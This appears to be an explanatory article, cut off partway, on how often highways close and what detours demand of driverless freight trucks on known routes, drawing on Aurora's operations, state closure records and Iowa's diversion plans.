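# Highway closures, detours and other rare disruptions in driverless driving on known routes

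## What is a driverless service on a known route, and why was it expected to be easy?

A driverless freight service on a known route runs trucks back and forth along the same highway, with nobody in the cab who is responsible for driving or for taking over. In the United States, the typical run is several hundred miles of interstate between two freight yards on the outskirts of large cities. Aurora Innovation opened the first such commercial service on US public roads in 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The driving looks easy because the truck encounters the same lanes, exits and bridges every day.

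Even on a known route, a flood, fire, crash or roadworks occasionally shuts every lane in one direction. This is called a closure, while a lane closure shuts only some of the lanes. During a closure, traffic has to wait or follow a detour, the replacement route around the closed stretch. An encounter is one occasion on which a vehicle reaches a closure or some other disruption on its route. Whether the vehicle stays safe and whether it completes the trip are separate questions that are easily confused. A truck that waits on the shoulder for six hours may have stayed safe but has not delivered its load on time, while a truck that drives past the cones and arrives on schedule may have driven unsafely.

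### How the service works

A driverless service uses an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but a human driver remains responsible. Aurora's ADS, the Aurora Driver, uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes in some detail how the company prepares a route. It decides where it wants to operate and lists the roads, conditions and restrictions there. Its engineers simulate the situations they expect, while trained operators drive the road by hand to gather data and get to know it. The engineers then review the data and build any abilities the system still lacks. In further tests, the truck drives itself with an operator in the seat, and notable events from those trips become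 new simulations.

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a public road. Aurora stages some of them, such as a person lying in a lane, on closed tracks and generates others in software. For events its trucks have never encountered, it starts from the US road-safety regulator's catalogue of crash types and varies each one many times. The catalogue covers how vehicles collide, so Aurora has to prepare for closures and detours some other way.

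The truck also carries a high-definition (HD) map, which stores the detailed positions of lanes, signs and traffic lights. The ADS compares this map with what its sensors see, which helps it locate the truck precisely. When a truck encounters something unexpected, such as a closed lane, Aurora can correct the map and share the correction with all its other trucks. The first truck to arrive still has to handle the change with an outdated map.

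Aurora completes a safety case before it removes the operator from the cab. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and ties each of those to evidence. While an operator is in the cab, part of the argument covers how the company hires and trains operators and whether they can control the vehicle. Without an operator, those claims no longer apply, and Aurora has to show by other means that the truck is safe. Aurora built its first driverless safety case for a single route, between a terminal south of Dallas and one north of Houston.

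Both terminals stand outside the dense parts of their cities, so the truck does little driving off the highway. Staff inspect it before and after each trip. The basic service is a highway run between two controlled yards, though Aurora planned to explore delivering directly to some customers' premises, which would add local roads at either end.

### The operational design domain

A developer allows its ADS to drive only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system was designed for. Aurora published the following for its launch and the rest of 2025.

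| Condition | Aurora's stated domain |
|---|---|
| Area | Public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, with routes linking Dallas and Houston, Fort Worth and El Paso, and El Paso and Phoenix |
| Roads | Highways, frontage roads (which run beside a highway), arterials and connecting roads on the route; asphalt, concrete or gravel |
| Speed | Roads with limits of 25 to 75 mph; the truck normally cruises at 65 mph |
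| Surroundings | Suburban and urban areas, including dense traffic |
| Time | Day and night |
| Roadworks | Construction and work zones with cones and barriers |
| Weather | Light to medium rain; at launch, sustained winds up to 25 mph and gusts up to 35 mph |
| Excluded | Icy roads |

Aurora (2025) announced the start of driverless night runs only at the end of July, about three months after launch.

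Work zones are on the list, so the truck is expected to handle a lane closure with ordinary cones, but it may not be able to follow a detour. Aurora's software does not allow autonomous driving outside the ODD and restricts the truck's routing by features such as road type, road speed and traffic-control devices. The company also commits to operating commercially only where it has validated the system's proficiency. A frontage road beside the interstate might meet these conditions, but a county road ten miles away with an unfamiliar junction and a low bridge might well not, even if police are directing other trucks along it.

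Routing rules cannot cover every situation, so the truck also monitors for conditions outside its ODD while it drives. If rain or dust fouls the sensors, the truck cleans them. If visibility is still too poor for normal driving, it slows down. In severe cases it heads for a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state an ADS brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. Aurora gives the example of pulling over somewhere safe, at an exit or on the shoulder, to wait out a storm.

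The same triggers can alert a specialist at the company's command center. The specialist gives remote assistance, which means advice or permission while the ADS keeps control of the driving.

The ODD is a boundary that the developer writes down. A condition is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which the system was trained and tested, and nobody can list all such conditions in advance. Ice is outside Aurora's ODD. The company knows that roads freeze and has not designed its system for ice, so it does not deploy trucks when roads are icy. But an out-of-distribution event can also happen within the ODD. For example, a helicopter could land on a dry Texas interstate at noon, within every limit in the table. Aurora has not explicitly trained its system to detect aircraft. It predicts that the truck would track the helicopter as a generic object and steer around it, but this is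 not a test result.

A detour can take a truck outside its ODD or into a situation missing from its training data. A plain, well-marked state road may look much like thousands of miles of training data and still be outside the ODD because the developer has never approved it. On an approved interstate, a police officer with a flashlight directing trucks the wrong way down an entry ramp may be a scene the system has never encountered. Software can check the truck's position against a list of approved roads, or the wind against a limit of 25 mph, but it has no comparable check for whether a scene is unfamiliar. If it doesn't detect from the sensor data that something is wrong, it drives on, and the outcome depends on how well its general abilities carry over. Aurora calls scenarios that are both unsafe and unknown to the designers the core challenge of this part of its safety work.

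### The case for an easy problem

There were good reasons to expect highways to be easier than city streets. A limited-access highway has no ordinary intersections and very few pedestrians. Traffic on each side moves one way, usually separated from oncoming traffic by a barrier or median. Lanes are wide, curves are gentle and signs follow a standard. A freight operator can also choose which highway to automate and when to send the truck out, while a taxi company has only some of that freedom.

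Xiaodi Hou, then at the trucking developer TuSimple, made a version of the argument based on data in slides from 2019 (Hou, in *Autonomous Driving*). A truck that averages 45 mph for 20 hours a day, 25 days a month, covers 22,500 miles a month. Hou put operating costs at $1.80 a mile and freight revenue at $1.60, so each mile of data cost the company a net 20 cents, or $4,500 per truck per month. Because the routes are fixed, Hou described them as a "1D structure", meaning a line rather than a city's web of streets and turns.

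A truck on a fixed route covers the same road far more often than one driving throughout a city. On a 600-mile route, one such truck would pass each point about 37 times a month, counting both directions, and a fleet of 50 would pass it nearly 1,900 times. If one truck drove the same monthly mileage in a city with 6,000 miles of street, it would cover each mile fewer than four times on average, and would make each possible turn at a corner even less often. Engineers who have watched the same on-ramp thousands of times, in varied weather and with both polite and rude drivers, should know nearly everything that usually happens there.

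A developer can also study past crashes on a known route. Aurora collected the fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022 and rebuilt them in simulation. It found 29 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the crash, and concluded that the system would have prevented all of them. Aurora did this evaluation itself, in its own simulator. Still, it is hard to imagine doing the same for every street a taxi might take.

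The weak point in the data argument is that the route is one-dimensional only in space. Its condition also changes over time, as when a road closes. A thousand passes over the open road provide little information about the night when water covers both lanes at mile 140, and almost nothing about the farm road that the police then choose as the detour, because the truck has never driven on it.

TuSimple also considered trucks difficult to automate. Hou's slides list their greater width and much greater length, slow acceleration and braking, and the need to perceive and plan at long range. The company bet that limiting the route would make up for these difficulties.

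### The argument from rare disruptions

In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), Chris Paxton, who writes a robotics newsletter, acknowledges that driving down the highway on a known route seems well defined and straightforward to automate. Paxton thinks this impression comes from judging the task by how often it goes well rather than by the potential for catastrophe, which is much greater on a highway because vehicles move faster and need far longer to stop.

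Applied to disruptions, the argument runs like this:

1. A disruption is unlikely on any one trip, but a service that runs long enough is almost certain to meet one.
2. On a divided highway, a vehicle that reaches a closure often cannot turn round, and may have no exit before the blockage.
3. The detour may follow roads that the developer has not mapped, tested or approved.
4. Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous to the truck and to everyone behind it.
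5. Nobody aboard can take the wheel, ask a police officer what to do, or set out warning lights.

The operator therefore needs either a system that can drive roads it was not prepared for or a dependable way to stop the truck somewhere safe and get help to it. Good performance on ordinary miles is weak evidence that the operator has either.

Even rare disruptions become nearly certain over enough trips. If the chance of an encounter on one trip is *p*, and trips are independent, the chance of at least one encounter in *n* trips is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If, for illustration, one trip in a thousand meets a closure, a truck that makes one trip a day has about a 31% chance of an encounter within a year, which a single owner might ignore. A fleet of 200 such trucks should expect 73 encounters a year. But closures tend to affect several trucks at once, so the trips are not fully independent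 and the encounters would come in clusters.

The median, barriers, one-way traffic and scarcity of junctions make an open highway easy to drive, but they also make it hard to turn around when the highway closes. In a city, a robotaxi that finds a street blocked can often turn at the next corner. How much a closure affects a truck depends on how early the truck learns of it. If it finds out two exits before the blockage, it still has choices.

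The premise about the detour is the one a developer can change most, because it could map and test the likely diversions along with the main route. But each road it adds makes the service less like a single line and reduces the advantage in Hou's argument.

Paxton's evidence mainly concerns stopping and the lack of a driver in the cab. Paxton thinks a disabled robotaxi on a highway needs no special handling, whereas a disabled truck may block several lanes or other drivers' view. This seems to understate the danger of the robotaxi, which is also a stationary object in fast traffic. US rules call for a driver to put out flares or similar warning devices beside a stopped truck. An automated truck cannot do this, which Paxton considers one of the major obstacles to Aurora's expansion.

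Chris Urmson, Aurora's co-founder and chief executive and a former technology chief at the robotaxi company Waymo, was blunter in a podcast interview reported by George (2024) in *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected*. Urmson called companies "ill-informed" for turning to trucking because "freeways are straight and there's not much happens there". A city has more to interact with, Urmson allowed, but a vehicle at low speed can simply stop, while a loaded truck at 70 mph cannot. Urmson has an interest in calling the problem hard, since that makes Aurora look good for staying in the business and paying for long-range lidar. Still, other companies' records fit this account. Paxton's list of companies that failed, withdrew or gave up on trucks includes Embark, Starsky Robotics, Locomation, Uber, Waymo and TuSimple, which retreated from the United States. Paxton blames regulation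 and safety concerns as well as the technology, and disruptions in particular may have had little to do with most of those exits.

### What a safe stop would settle

Those who expect known routes to be easy argue in reply that a truck that stops safely loses only time, and freight runs late every day. A human driver who finds the interstate closed may also park and wait, and no one considers the driver unsafe for doing so. On this view, the ADS does not have to handle the flooded underpass or the county road, as long as it can recognise that it should not go on and move out of the way of traffic.

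Hou's slides contain an early form of this idea, with human interventions classified by how much harm the system's mistake would do. Waiting too long, taking a detour or stopping at the roadside is "benign" because it is merely inefficient. Stopping in the lane is "costly", in the same class as failing to yield. Only accidents are "critical". Aurora's plan to slow down, leave the lanes and ask for remote help rests on a similar judgment.

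The reply is a good one, and it narrows the disagreement by giving up on completing the trip and defending only safety. But even safety requires the system to detect the closure before driving into it, and an exit or usable shoulder must be within reach. Hou's benign stop and the costly one may be no more than a lane's width apart. Where a bridge or work zone has no shoulder, or stopped traffic has already filled it, the truck may be unable to avoid the costly stop.

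Lost time matters too. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) advertised 100% on-time performance over the first 100,000 driverless miles. A large fleet that parks at every closure cannot keep up that record, though a small one with some control over its departure times can for a while. If a parked truck needs hands-on help, someone also has to drive out to it.

### Where the services stand

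Aurora's driverless mileage has grown quickly from a small base. It had passed 20,000 miles by the end of June 2025, and the company had three driverless trucks soon afterwards. The total passed 100,000 miles in early October and 250,000 the following January. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reports nearly 440,000 miles, a figure that Paxton dates to June 2026. The network tripled to ten routes in February, when Aurora (2026) also reported no collisions attributable to its system, and it still had ten routes in July. At 600 miles a trip, the length of the Fort Worth–El Paso route, 440,000 miles is about 730 trips. The true number is higher because some routes are shorter, but it is still a modest sample for studying rare closures.

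These driverless totals also include miles with an observer in the cab. A couple of weeks after the May 2025 launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless on the grounds that its system did the driving. An observer may make little difference on ordinary highway miles but could make a large one at a closure, where a person can at least speak to the police or set out a warning triangle. Miles with an observer are therefore poor evidence of how a truck with no one in it would handle a closure.

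Aurora's second generation of trucks, built on a different manufacturer's vehicle, is meant to run without that observer. The company unveiled it on July 22, 2026 and plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). If a truck blows a tire, Aurora will send an employee to it.

Kodiak AI is close behind. It does haul sand for oil and gas drilling in confined areas, but it was also already back on the interstate when Paxton described it as having left, "perhaps one day to return". Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported later that September that Kodiak's trucks were running between Dallas and Houston on I-45 with a safety observer aboard. The company says the observer has not had to take control on these runs, and it planned to remove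 the observer by the end of 2026. On December 1, Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the driverless highway debut as approaching. Kodiak and Aurora also hold the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Other developers include Gatik, which concentrates on short, repeated delivery routes, and Waabi and Bot Auto, which are working on long-haul trucks. Hou founded Bot Auto after leaving TuSimple.

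*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo was offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Paxton also wrote that truly driverless highway rides were hard to find, citing Waymo's back-road route to San Francisco's airport, but this was wrong as a general statement.

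The claim came closer to the truth two months later. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, and that the company suspended freeway rides in all five areas the same day. The department imposed the ban because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, the kind of disruption at issue here. Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but the California ban on driverless freeway operation stands until the company shows the department that it has corrected the fault.

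## How often are highways closed or blocked?

Some freight highways close dozens of times a year and others only a few times. Interstate 80 in Wyoming has some of the most detailed records. It crosses high, windy country, and semi-trucks make up about 46% of its traffic, according to the Wyoming Department of Transportation (WYDOT, 2023). Aurora does not run there, and winters are much harsher than on its Texas routes, so the Wyoming figures are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

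### Full closures

The Wyoming Department of Transportation fully closed I-80 for about 87 hours, or 1.0% of the year, from September 2025 through August 2026. This total is based on the share of hours closed in each of twelve monthly reports, from WYDOT (2025) to WYDOT (2026).

| Months | Hours closed to all traffic | Share of time closed to all traffic | Share of time closed to at least some commercial vehicles |
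|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 2 | 0.1% | 13% |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 5 | 0.2% | 31% |
| March–May 2026 | 65 | 2.9% | 20% |
| June–August 2026 | 15 | 0.7% | 4% |

Surprisingly, WYDOT's January report that year shows no full closures, while the March report shows 26 hours and the May report 24. Wyoming's other main interstates were fully closed for much less time over the same twelve months, about 15 hours on I-25 and 11 on I-90.

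The last column of the table includes closures to light, tall vehicles in strong wind, which is why the December report shows I-80 closed to commercial vehicles for 42.51% of the month but to everyone for 0.05%. Loaded trucks can usually keep driving during these wind closures. For example, a closure on one stretch in February 2026 applied to tall vehicles under 20,000 pounds, far below the weight of a loaded tractor-trailer. A driverless truck might still have to stop, because Aurora's gust limit at launch was 35 mph regardless of the truck's weight.

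The 1.0% figure is approximate. WYDOT counts the whole route as closed when any section is, so a truck that drives only part of I-80, or drives in the direction that stayed open, would meet fewer closures. But the monthly totals may be too low. SweetwaterNOW's *Road conditions for February 18, 2026 at 7:15 a.m* (2026) listed westbound I-80 west of Laramie as closed, in a notice from 2:00 that morning. By 7:15 that closure had lasted more than five hours, but the total in WYDOT's February report works out to 4.9 hours for the whole month.

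The number of closures also varies a lot from year to year. WYDOT's *Yearly Road Closure Days* (2020) counts 54, 52, 34, 47 and 67 closures of I-80 in the five winters from 2015–16 to 2019–20, an average of 51 between October and May. I-25 averaged 17 and I-90 averaged seven. Late in the winter of 2019–20, after 54 closures, the section of I-80 closed the longest had been shut for a total of about 338 hours, according to 106.3 Cowboy Country's *I-80 in Wyo. Has Been Closed 54 Times Since Oct. 1*. That is an average of 6.3 hours per closure if all 54 covered that section, but some presumably did not, so the average there was longer.

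WYDOT's then director, Luke Reiner, gave only two reasons for closing a road, "visibility and crashes", in Cowboy State Daily's *Interstate 80 Closed a Record Amount of Times This Year* (2020). The two overlap, since snow causes many of the crashes. I-80 averaged 1,621 crashes a year from 2018 to 2022, and 54% of those involving commercial vehicles were related to winter weather. Most crashes leave at least one lane open. Even if crashes had caused every closure, only about one crash in 30 would have closed the road.

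Traffic often causes closures on mountain passes. Klepach and Loebsack (2025), writing for Washington State's transportation department, attribute most pass closures to drivers who are unprepared for the conditions. Spun-out trucks were the main reason for closures in the winter of 2021–22, an official told The Spokesman-Review. Snoqualmie Pass on I-90 was closed for 90 hours in January 2022, slightly longer than all of I-80's full closures combined in the twelve months above.

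Comparable yearly closure totals for I-45, I-20 and I-10 in Texas and Arizona are hard to find, as are counts of highway closures caused by flooding, wildfire or smoke. The evidence for those hazards is mostly individual events, which don't show how often closures happen.

### Lane closures

Lane closures are much more common than full closures. I-81, a truck route, runs 325 miles through Virginia, according to VDOT's *81 Insider*. The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *I-81 Program Progress Report* (2025) counts 1,980 incidents there in 2023 and 2024 that closed at least one lane for an hour or more. They lasted 4,201 hours in total, or a little over two hours each on average, and were split almost evenly between the two directions. On one northbound stretch, crashed or broken-down tractor-trailers accounted for two-thirds of the 2024 incidents.

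Incidents also caused more than half of the congestion on I-81, while a lack of capacity caused only 21%, according to an earlier study cited in America's Transportation Awards' *I-81 Corridor Operations Expansion Program*.

Shorter blockages are more common still, and clearance times vary by location. *Average Time to Clear Traffic Incidents*, from Missouri's transportation department (MoDOT), reports that 2,950 incidents in St. Louis in one quarter took an average of 27.4 minutes to clear. On rural stretches of I-44, MoDOT reported an average of 94.1 minutes for 50 incidents in a quarter of fiscal 2024. Driverless freight routes are mostly rural, so the longer figure is probably the better guide. Iowa DOT's *Traffic Management Center Performance Measurements* (2025) reports 3,165 incidents in October 2025, of which 264 blocked a lane. Clearing all lanes after a crash took an average of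 1 hour 3 minutes.

These averages may not measure the same thing. The Federal Highway Administration's *Process for Establishing, Implementing, and Institutionalizing a Traffic Incident Management Performance Measurement* distinguishes roadway clearance time, which ends when all lanes are open, from incident clearance time, which ends when the last responder leaves. Between those two points, traffic can pass, but tow trucks and police cars may still fill the shoulder that a driverless truck would use if it had to stop.

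Planned roadworks can last for months. ADOT, Arizona's transportation department, planned to reduce I-10 to one lane each way at two bridges near Bowie from June 23, 2026. In *Crews nearing completion of first of four segments* (2026), ADOT told drivers to expect more construction farther west, between Phoenix and Casa Grande. During such work, a truck driving between El Paso and Phoenix meets a lane closure on practically every trip. The operator knows about these closures in advance, though the position of the cones may change overnight.

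### Closures on driverless freight routes

Aurora's network includes the El Paso–Phoenix and Fort Worth–Phoenix routes, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. Both follow I-10 across the Lordsburg Playa, a dry lakebed in New Mexico near the Arizona border. Dust blown from the playa and the grazed land around it can cut visibility to zero within seconds.

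New Mexico's transportation department has counted more than 120 dust events in this corridor since 2012, with 21 deaths, according to KUNM's *Small county bears a large burden as deadly dust storms wreak havoc* (2026). This averages at least eight events a year. Some of these events close the highway, but the department's figure counts dust events, not closures.

In July 2017, dust closed I-10 near Lordsburg for nearly two hours from around 4 p.m., according to KVIA's *Blowing dust closes I-10 at New Mexico-Arizona border* (2017). The authorities sent traffic onto US 70. When the westbound lanes reopened, eastbound traffic could still use only the passing lane. On August 12, 2025, another storm closed 61 miles of I-10, between mile markers 20 and 81, according to The Watchers (2025). Visibility began to improve at about 6:30 p.m.

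Damage to a bridge caused a different sort of closure on the same part of I-10. On the morning of March 7, 2025, a truck carrying an excavator hit the bridge at Exit 24. KRWG's *I-10 West closed at Lordsburg due to crash* (2025) reports that westbound traffic had to leave by the exit ramp and rejoin the highway on the other side, a very short detour. The damage led to a planned closure in December, when rebuilding began. KOTS's *I-10 westbound lanes closed for bridge repairs near Lordsburg* describes the same ramp detour and reports that the bridge was due to reopen in early 2026.

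A more ordinary closure happened early on August 1, 2026. KVIA's *I-10 West shut down after traffic incident* (2026), published at 3:17 a.m. local time, reports that an incident near Vinton, just outside El Paso, had shut all westbound lanes. Deputies were stopping traffic at the Westway exit and sending it along North Desert Boulevard, the frontage road, until drivers could rejoin I-10 past Anthony. A truck driving to Phoenix that night would have had to follow the deputies' directions.

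In early December 2026, a three-vehicle crash also closed all northbound lanes of I-45, the Dallas–Houston highway, near North Main Street in Houston (Kite, 2026, *Fiery three-vehicle crash shuts down all northbound lanes of I-45*). Aurora's original terminal is north of the city, so a truck running only between its two terminals would not have reached the closure, but one delivering to a customer in central Houston might have.

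### The chance that one trip meets a closure

Suppose a highway closes *N* times a year in the truck's direction of travel, for *D* hours each time. The truck encounters a particular closure if it reaches that place during those *D* hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a trip at a random time has a *D* / 8,760 chance of doing so. With *N* closures that do not overlap, the chance that the trip meets one is about

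*N* × *D* / 8,760.

The formula does not include time on the road because the truck passes each point only once per trip. A longer route raises *N* because it has more places that can close.

If a route had 50 closures a year of 4 hours each, it would be closed for 200 hours a year, and each trip would have a 2.3% chance of encountering a closure. A driver who made the trip once a week would encounter about one a year. A fleet of 100 trucks, each making two trips a day, would make 73,000 trips a year and encounter a closure about 1,670 times, or four to five times a day.

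Measured figures from Wyoming and Virginia, and a rough assumption for dust near Lordsburg, range widely around that example. The table applies each to the same 73,000 trips.

| Route and type of closure | Hours per year | Chance per trip | Encounters per year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-80 in Wyoming, full closures | 87 | 1.0% | 730 |
| I-25 in Wyoming, full closures | 15 | 0.2% | 120 |
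| I-10 near Lordsburg, dust closures only (assumed) | 10 | 0.1% | 80 |
| I-81 in Virginia, lane closures of an hour or more, northbound | 1,040 | 12% | 8,700 |

The dust row is illustrative and assumes five closures a year, fewer than the yearly number of dust events, each lasting two hours, about as long as the one in 2017. It leaves out crashes, floods and damaged bridges between El Paso and Phoenix, which would raise the chance of meeting a full closure. On these assumptions, dust at this one place would be enough to reach the illustrative one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier. The 12% for I-81 means an average of 0.12 lane closures per trip. The chance of meeting at least one is closer to 11%, because some trips meet two.

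The estimates include every trip that would have encountered a closure if the truck had left on schedule. In practice, an operator that knows about a closure can avoid some of these encounters by keeping its trucks in the yard.

The closures that trucks encounter are also longer than the average closure. Suppose a highway has nine one-hour closures and one that lasts 31 hours. The average is four hours, but the long closure accounts for 31 of the 40 closed hours, so a truck that runs into a closure has a 78% chance of being in that one. An operator that plans for the average clearance time will underestimate how long its trucks wait. In Virginia, a few very long incidents distorted the average incident duration between Lexington and Staunton.

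### Clusters

The formula gives a yearly average, but closures are not spread evenly over the year. Associated Press' *I-10 reopens after storm closed lanes in Arizona-New Mexico* reports that dust shut a 62-mile stretch of I-10 for the fourth time in two weeks. If each of those closures lasted two hours, a trip on that stretch during those two weeks had a 2.4% chance of encountering one, about 20 times the yearly average assumed in the table.

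The risk of a closure also depends on the time of day. The dust closures of 2017 and 2025 came in the late afternoon or early evening, and the one in the Associated Press report ended at about 7 p.m. A truck that always crossed the playa before dawn would probably avoid many of these storms, but it could still encounter a night crash like the one at Vinton.

One storm can close several stretches of highway at once. On March 18, 2025, dust caused closures on I-10 "in rapid succession" and visibility was low or zero in places from Las Cruces to the Texas line, according to KRWG's *Major roadways close due to blowing dust* (2025). A truck that got past one closure could soon have reached another.

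Clustering means that many of a fleet's trucks need help at the same time. In the illustrative example, about four trucks an hour pass any given point in each direction, so a four-hour closure affects about 17 of them. If there are 50 closures a year in each direction, the 1,670 encounters would come in roughly 100 batches. An operator with enough staff for four or five encounters a day would be badly short-staffed on days when a closure happens.

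The averages may also get worse. Bill Hutchinson of New Mexico's transportation department told KUNM that drought has made the land around the playa more fragile and that climate change will worsen conditions. The department has spent millions of dollars on replanting, keeping cattle out and retaining water.

### Disruptions missing from the data

WYDOT's monthly percentages exclude single-lane closures, ramp closures and lane restrictions for construction. A closed ramp can matter as much as a closed highway if the truck needs that ramp to reach its terminal. For example, a crash in February 2025 closed the westbound I-80 tunnel in southwestern Wyoming, and WYDOT did not reopen it to two lanes until October 29, according to News Letter Journal's *I-80 tunnels reopen before first snowfall*. Yet WYDOT's October report shows I-80 closed to all traffic for 0.12% of the month, presumably because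 vehicles could still get through another way.

Very short closures are also likely to go unrecorded, such as when a trooper holds traffic for ten minutes while a wrecker drags a trailer off the road. They add little to the chance of encountering a closure, since a hundred of them in a year would total 17 hours, or a 0.2% chance per trip. But the truck must still recognise that the road is blocked and stop in time for each one it meets.

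I-10 can also be dangerous well before it is officially closed, because it stays open until someone can get there to close it. In Hidalgo County, which includes Lordsburg, one or two deputies usually handle a dust pileup alone, and backup may be 60 miles away. A lieutenant who reached an 11-car pileup that killed three people in 2025 told KUNM that the dust was too thick to find the people screaming for help.

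## What does a detour ask of the driver?

A detour may run only from one ramp to the next, as at the damaged bridge near Lordsburg, or it may take a long-haul truck through the middle of a town. Iowa has permanent incident plans for all of its interstates, according to the National Operations Center of Excellence, and one of them shows turn by turn what a driver would have to do on the second, harder kind of detour.

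### Iowa's Plan 2614

Plan 2614 is for a closure of westbound I-80 between exits 60 and 54, in the farmland of western Iowa. On the local detour in Iowa DOT's *Freeway Diversion*, last updated in April 2022, a driver has to:

1. leave I-80 at exit 60 and go south on US 6/US 71;
2. turn right at a stop sign, staying on US 6/US 71;
3. drive west through the town of Atlantic, past nine traffic signals;
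4. turn right onto Poplar Street;
5. turn left onto Iowa 83;
6. turn right onto Iowa 173 and follow it north to I-80 at exit 54.

The detour is about 18 miles long, compared with about six miles on the interstate. The planners expected traffic to back up at almost every step, including on the exit ramp, where the queue could reach back onto I-80. Responders put temporary detour signs at most of the turns. At the left turn onto Iowa 83, they initially only monitor traffic, so a driver may have to rely on the ordinary route signs. At busy times, or when it otherwise seems necessary, people direct traffic by hand at the stop sign, in Atlantic and at the next three turns. The driver then has to obey their gestures, which may contradict the traffic signal.

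The plan has no backup local route. A county road meets I-80 between the two exits, but the plan does not use it. Responders must also make sure that all oversize and overweight vehicles park safely, so the official procedure for some human truck drivers is to stop.

The regional detour is longer but easier. It goes north on US 71, west on Iowa 44 through Harlan and south on US 59, rejoining I-80 at exit 40. It is roughly 40 miles instead of 20 and has two stop signs and one traffic signal. If an ADS had to learn only one of the two routes, this would probably be the better choice.

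What responders do depends on how long they expect the blockage to last. If all lanes will be blocked for more than half an hour, they send all traffic onto the detours and post police at the difficult points. If the blockage will last more than two hours, they also put out cones and barricades. At peak times, Iowa DOT directs through traffic onto the regional route even when only one lane will be blocked for more than half an hour. A driverless truck could presumably stay in the queue in that case, since part of the highway is still open.

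The plan lists only one fixed message sign, at Alice Road in the western suburbs of Des Moines, more than 50 miles before exit 60. A truck at 65 mph takes at least 45 minutes to cover that distance, and any driver already past the sign when the message comes on will not see it. The planned wording also directs drivers to US 71 south for both detours, although the regional detour runs north. A driver who followed the sign would head for Atlantic, which has nine signals.

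Police used the regional route in July 2014, after a truck and a car collided in a construction zone at mile 52, killing one person. They sent westbound traffic along US 71, Iowa 44 and US 59, according to *Numerous accidents reported on I-80 in Cass & Pott. Counties Sunday* (Hanson, 2014). The local detour would not have helped, because it rejoins I-80 at exit 54, two miles before the crash site.

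### What changes off the highway

The table compares I-80 with the local detour, and includes truck restrictions that may apply on any such route.

| Feature | On the interstate | On a detour such as the one through Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Ramps only | Nine signals, a stop sign and several turns |
| Oncoming traffic | Across a median | Often in the next lane, and in the truck's way on left turns |
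| Pedestrians | Very rare | People crossing town streets, and responders standing in the road |
| Rail crossings | None at road level | Possible; a low trailer can get stuck on the tracks |
| Turning space | Long, gentle curves | Street corners, where a trailer cuts inside the path of the cab |
| Bridge height | Normally at least 4.9 m (16 feet) | Varies from road to road |
| Bridge weight | Built for heavy trucks | Some smaller bridges have lower limits |
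| Hazardous cargo | Often on an approved route | State or local rules may forbid it or require another road |
| Queues | Behind the blockage | Also on the exit ramp, at the stop sign and at the turns |

For a car, most of a detour is ordinary driving. A tractor-trailer may have to swing into the next lane to turn right, which it can do only if other drivers leave room. It also needs a much longer gap in oncoming traffic to turn left. On a detour, the truck has to make these turns in heavy traffic, because other interstate traffic has been diverted too.

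A detour can also lead to a bridge that is too low for the truck, a problem that driving skill cannot solve. The standard clearance on the interstates is 4.9 m (16 feet). When a project cannot meet it, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) asks on a form for an alternate route that does. An ordinary trailer is about 4.1 m (13.5 feet) tall and fits easily under a standard interstate bridge, but it is not guaranteed to fit under a bridge on a county road. The driver, or the software choosing the route, needs to know the truck's height and weight and the limits of every bridge on the way.

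Kersh, Dobbins and Abkowitz built a mapping method for checking alternate routes against truck restrictions, and found that the restrictions affected most of the routes they studied. A detour that works for cars may therefore need a separate route for trucks. A road that is physically suitable may still be illegal for hazardous cargo, because states can designate the roads such loads must use. Carriers of some radioactive materials must also follow a written route plan.

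Rail crossings also need coordination. Under Plan 2614, Iowa's traffic center is supposed to contact the railroad about key crossings on the detour, but the contact list includes no railroad. Iowa DOT's *Freeway Diversion* plan for exits 40 to 34, a little farther west, lists BNSF Railway. If no one warns the railroad, trains may keep running through a crossing where a line of diverted trucks has stopped.

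Some detours are simpler than this. For I-280, which crosses the Mississippi at Davenport, the regional route in Iowa DOT's *Freeway Diversion* plan stays on I-80, I-74 and I-280, while the local route has several turns and signals. In Council Bluffs, Iowa DOT's plan for I-29 sends traffic along frontage roads. The city has special signal timings for emergencies there, and permanent signs with arrows that crews move to match the detour in use. A driverless truck would have a much easier time where other highways run nearby and the detour equipment is already in place.

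### Detours in Texas and Arizona

Published plans as detailed as Iowa's are hard to find for freight corridors in Texas and Arizona. Notices of individual closures show a similar contrast between cities and open country.

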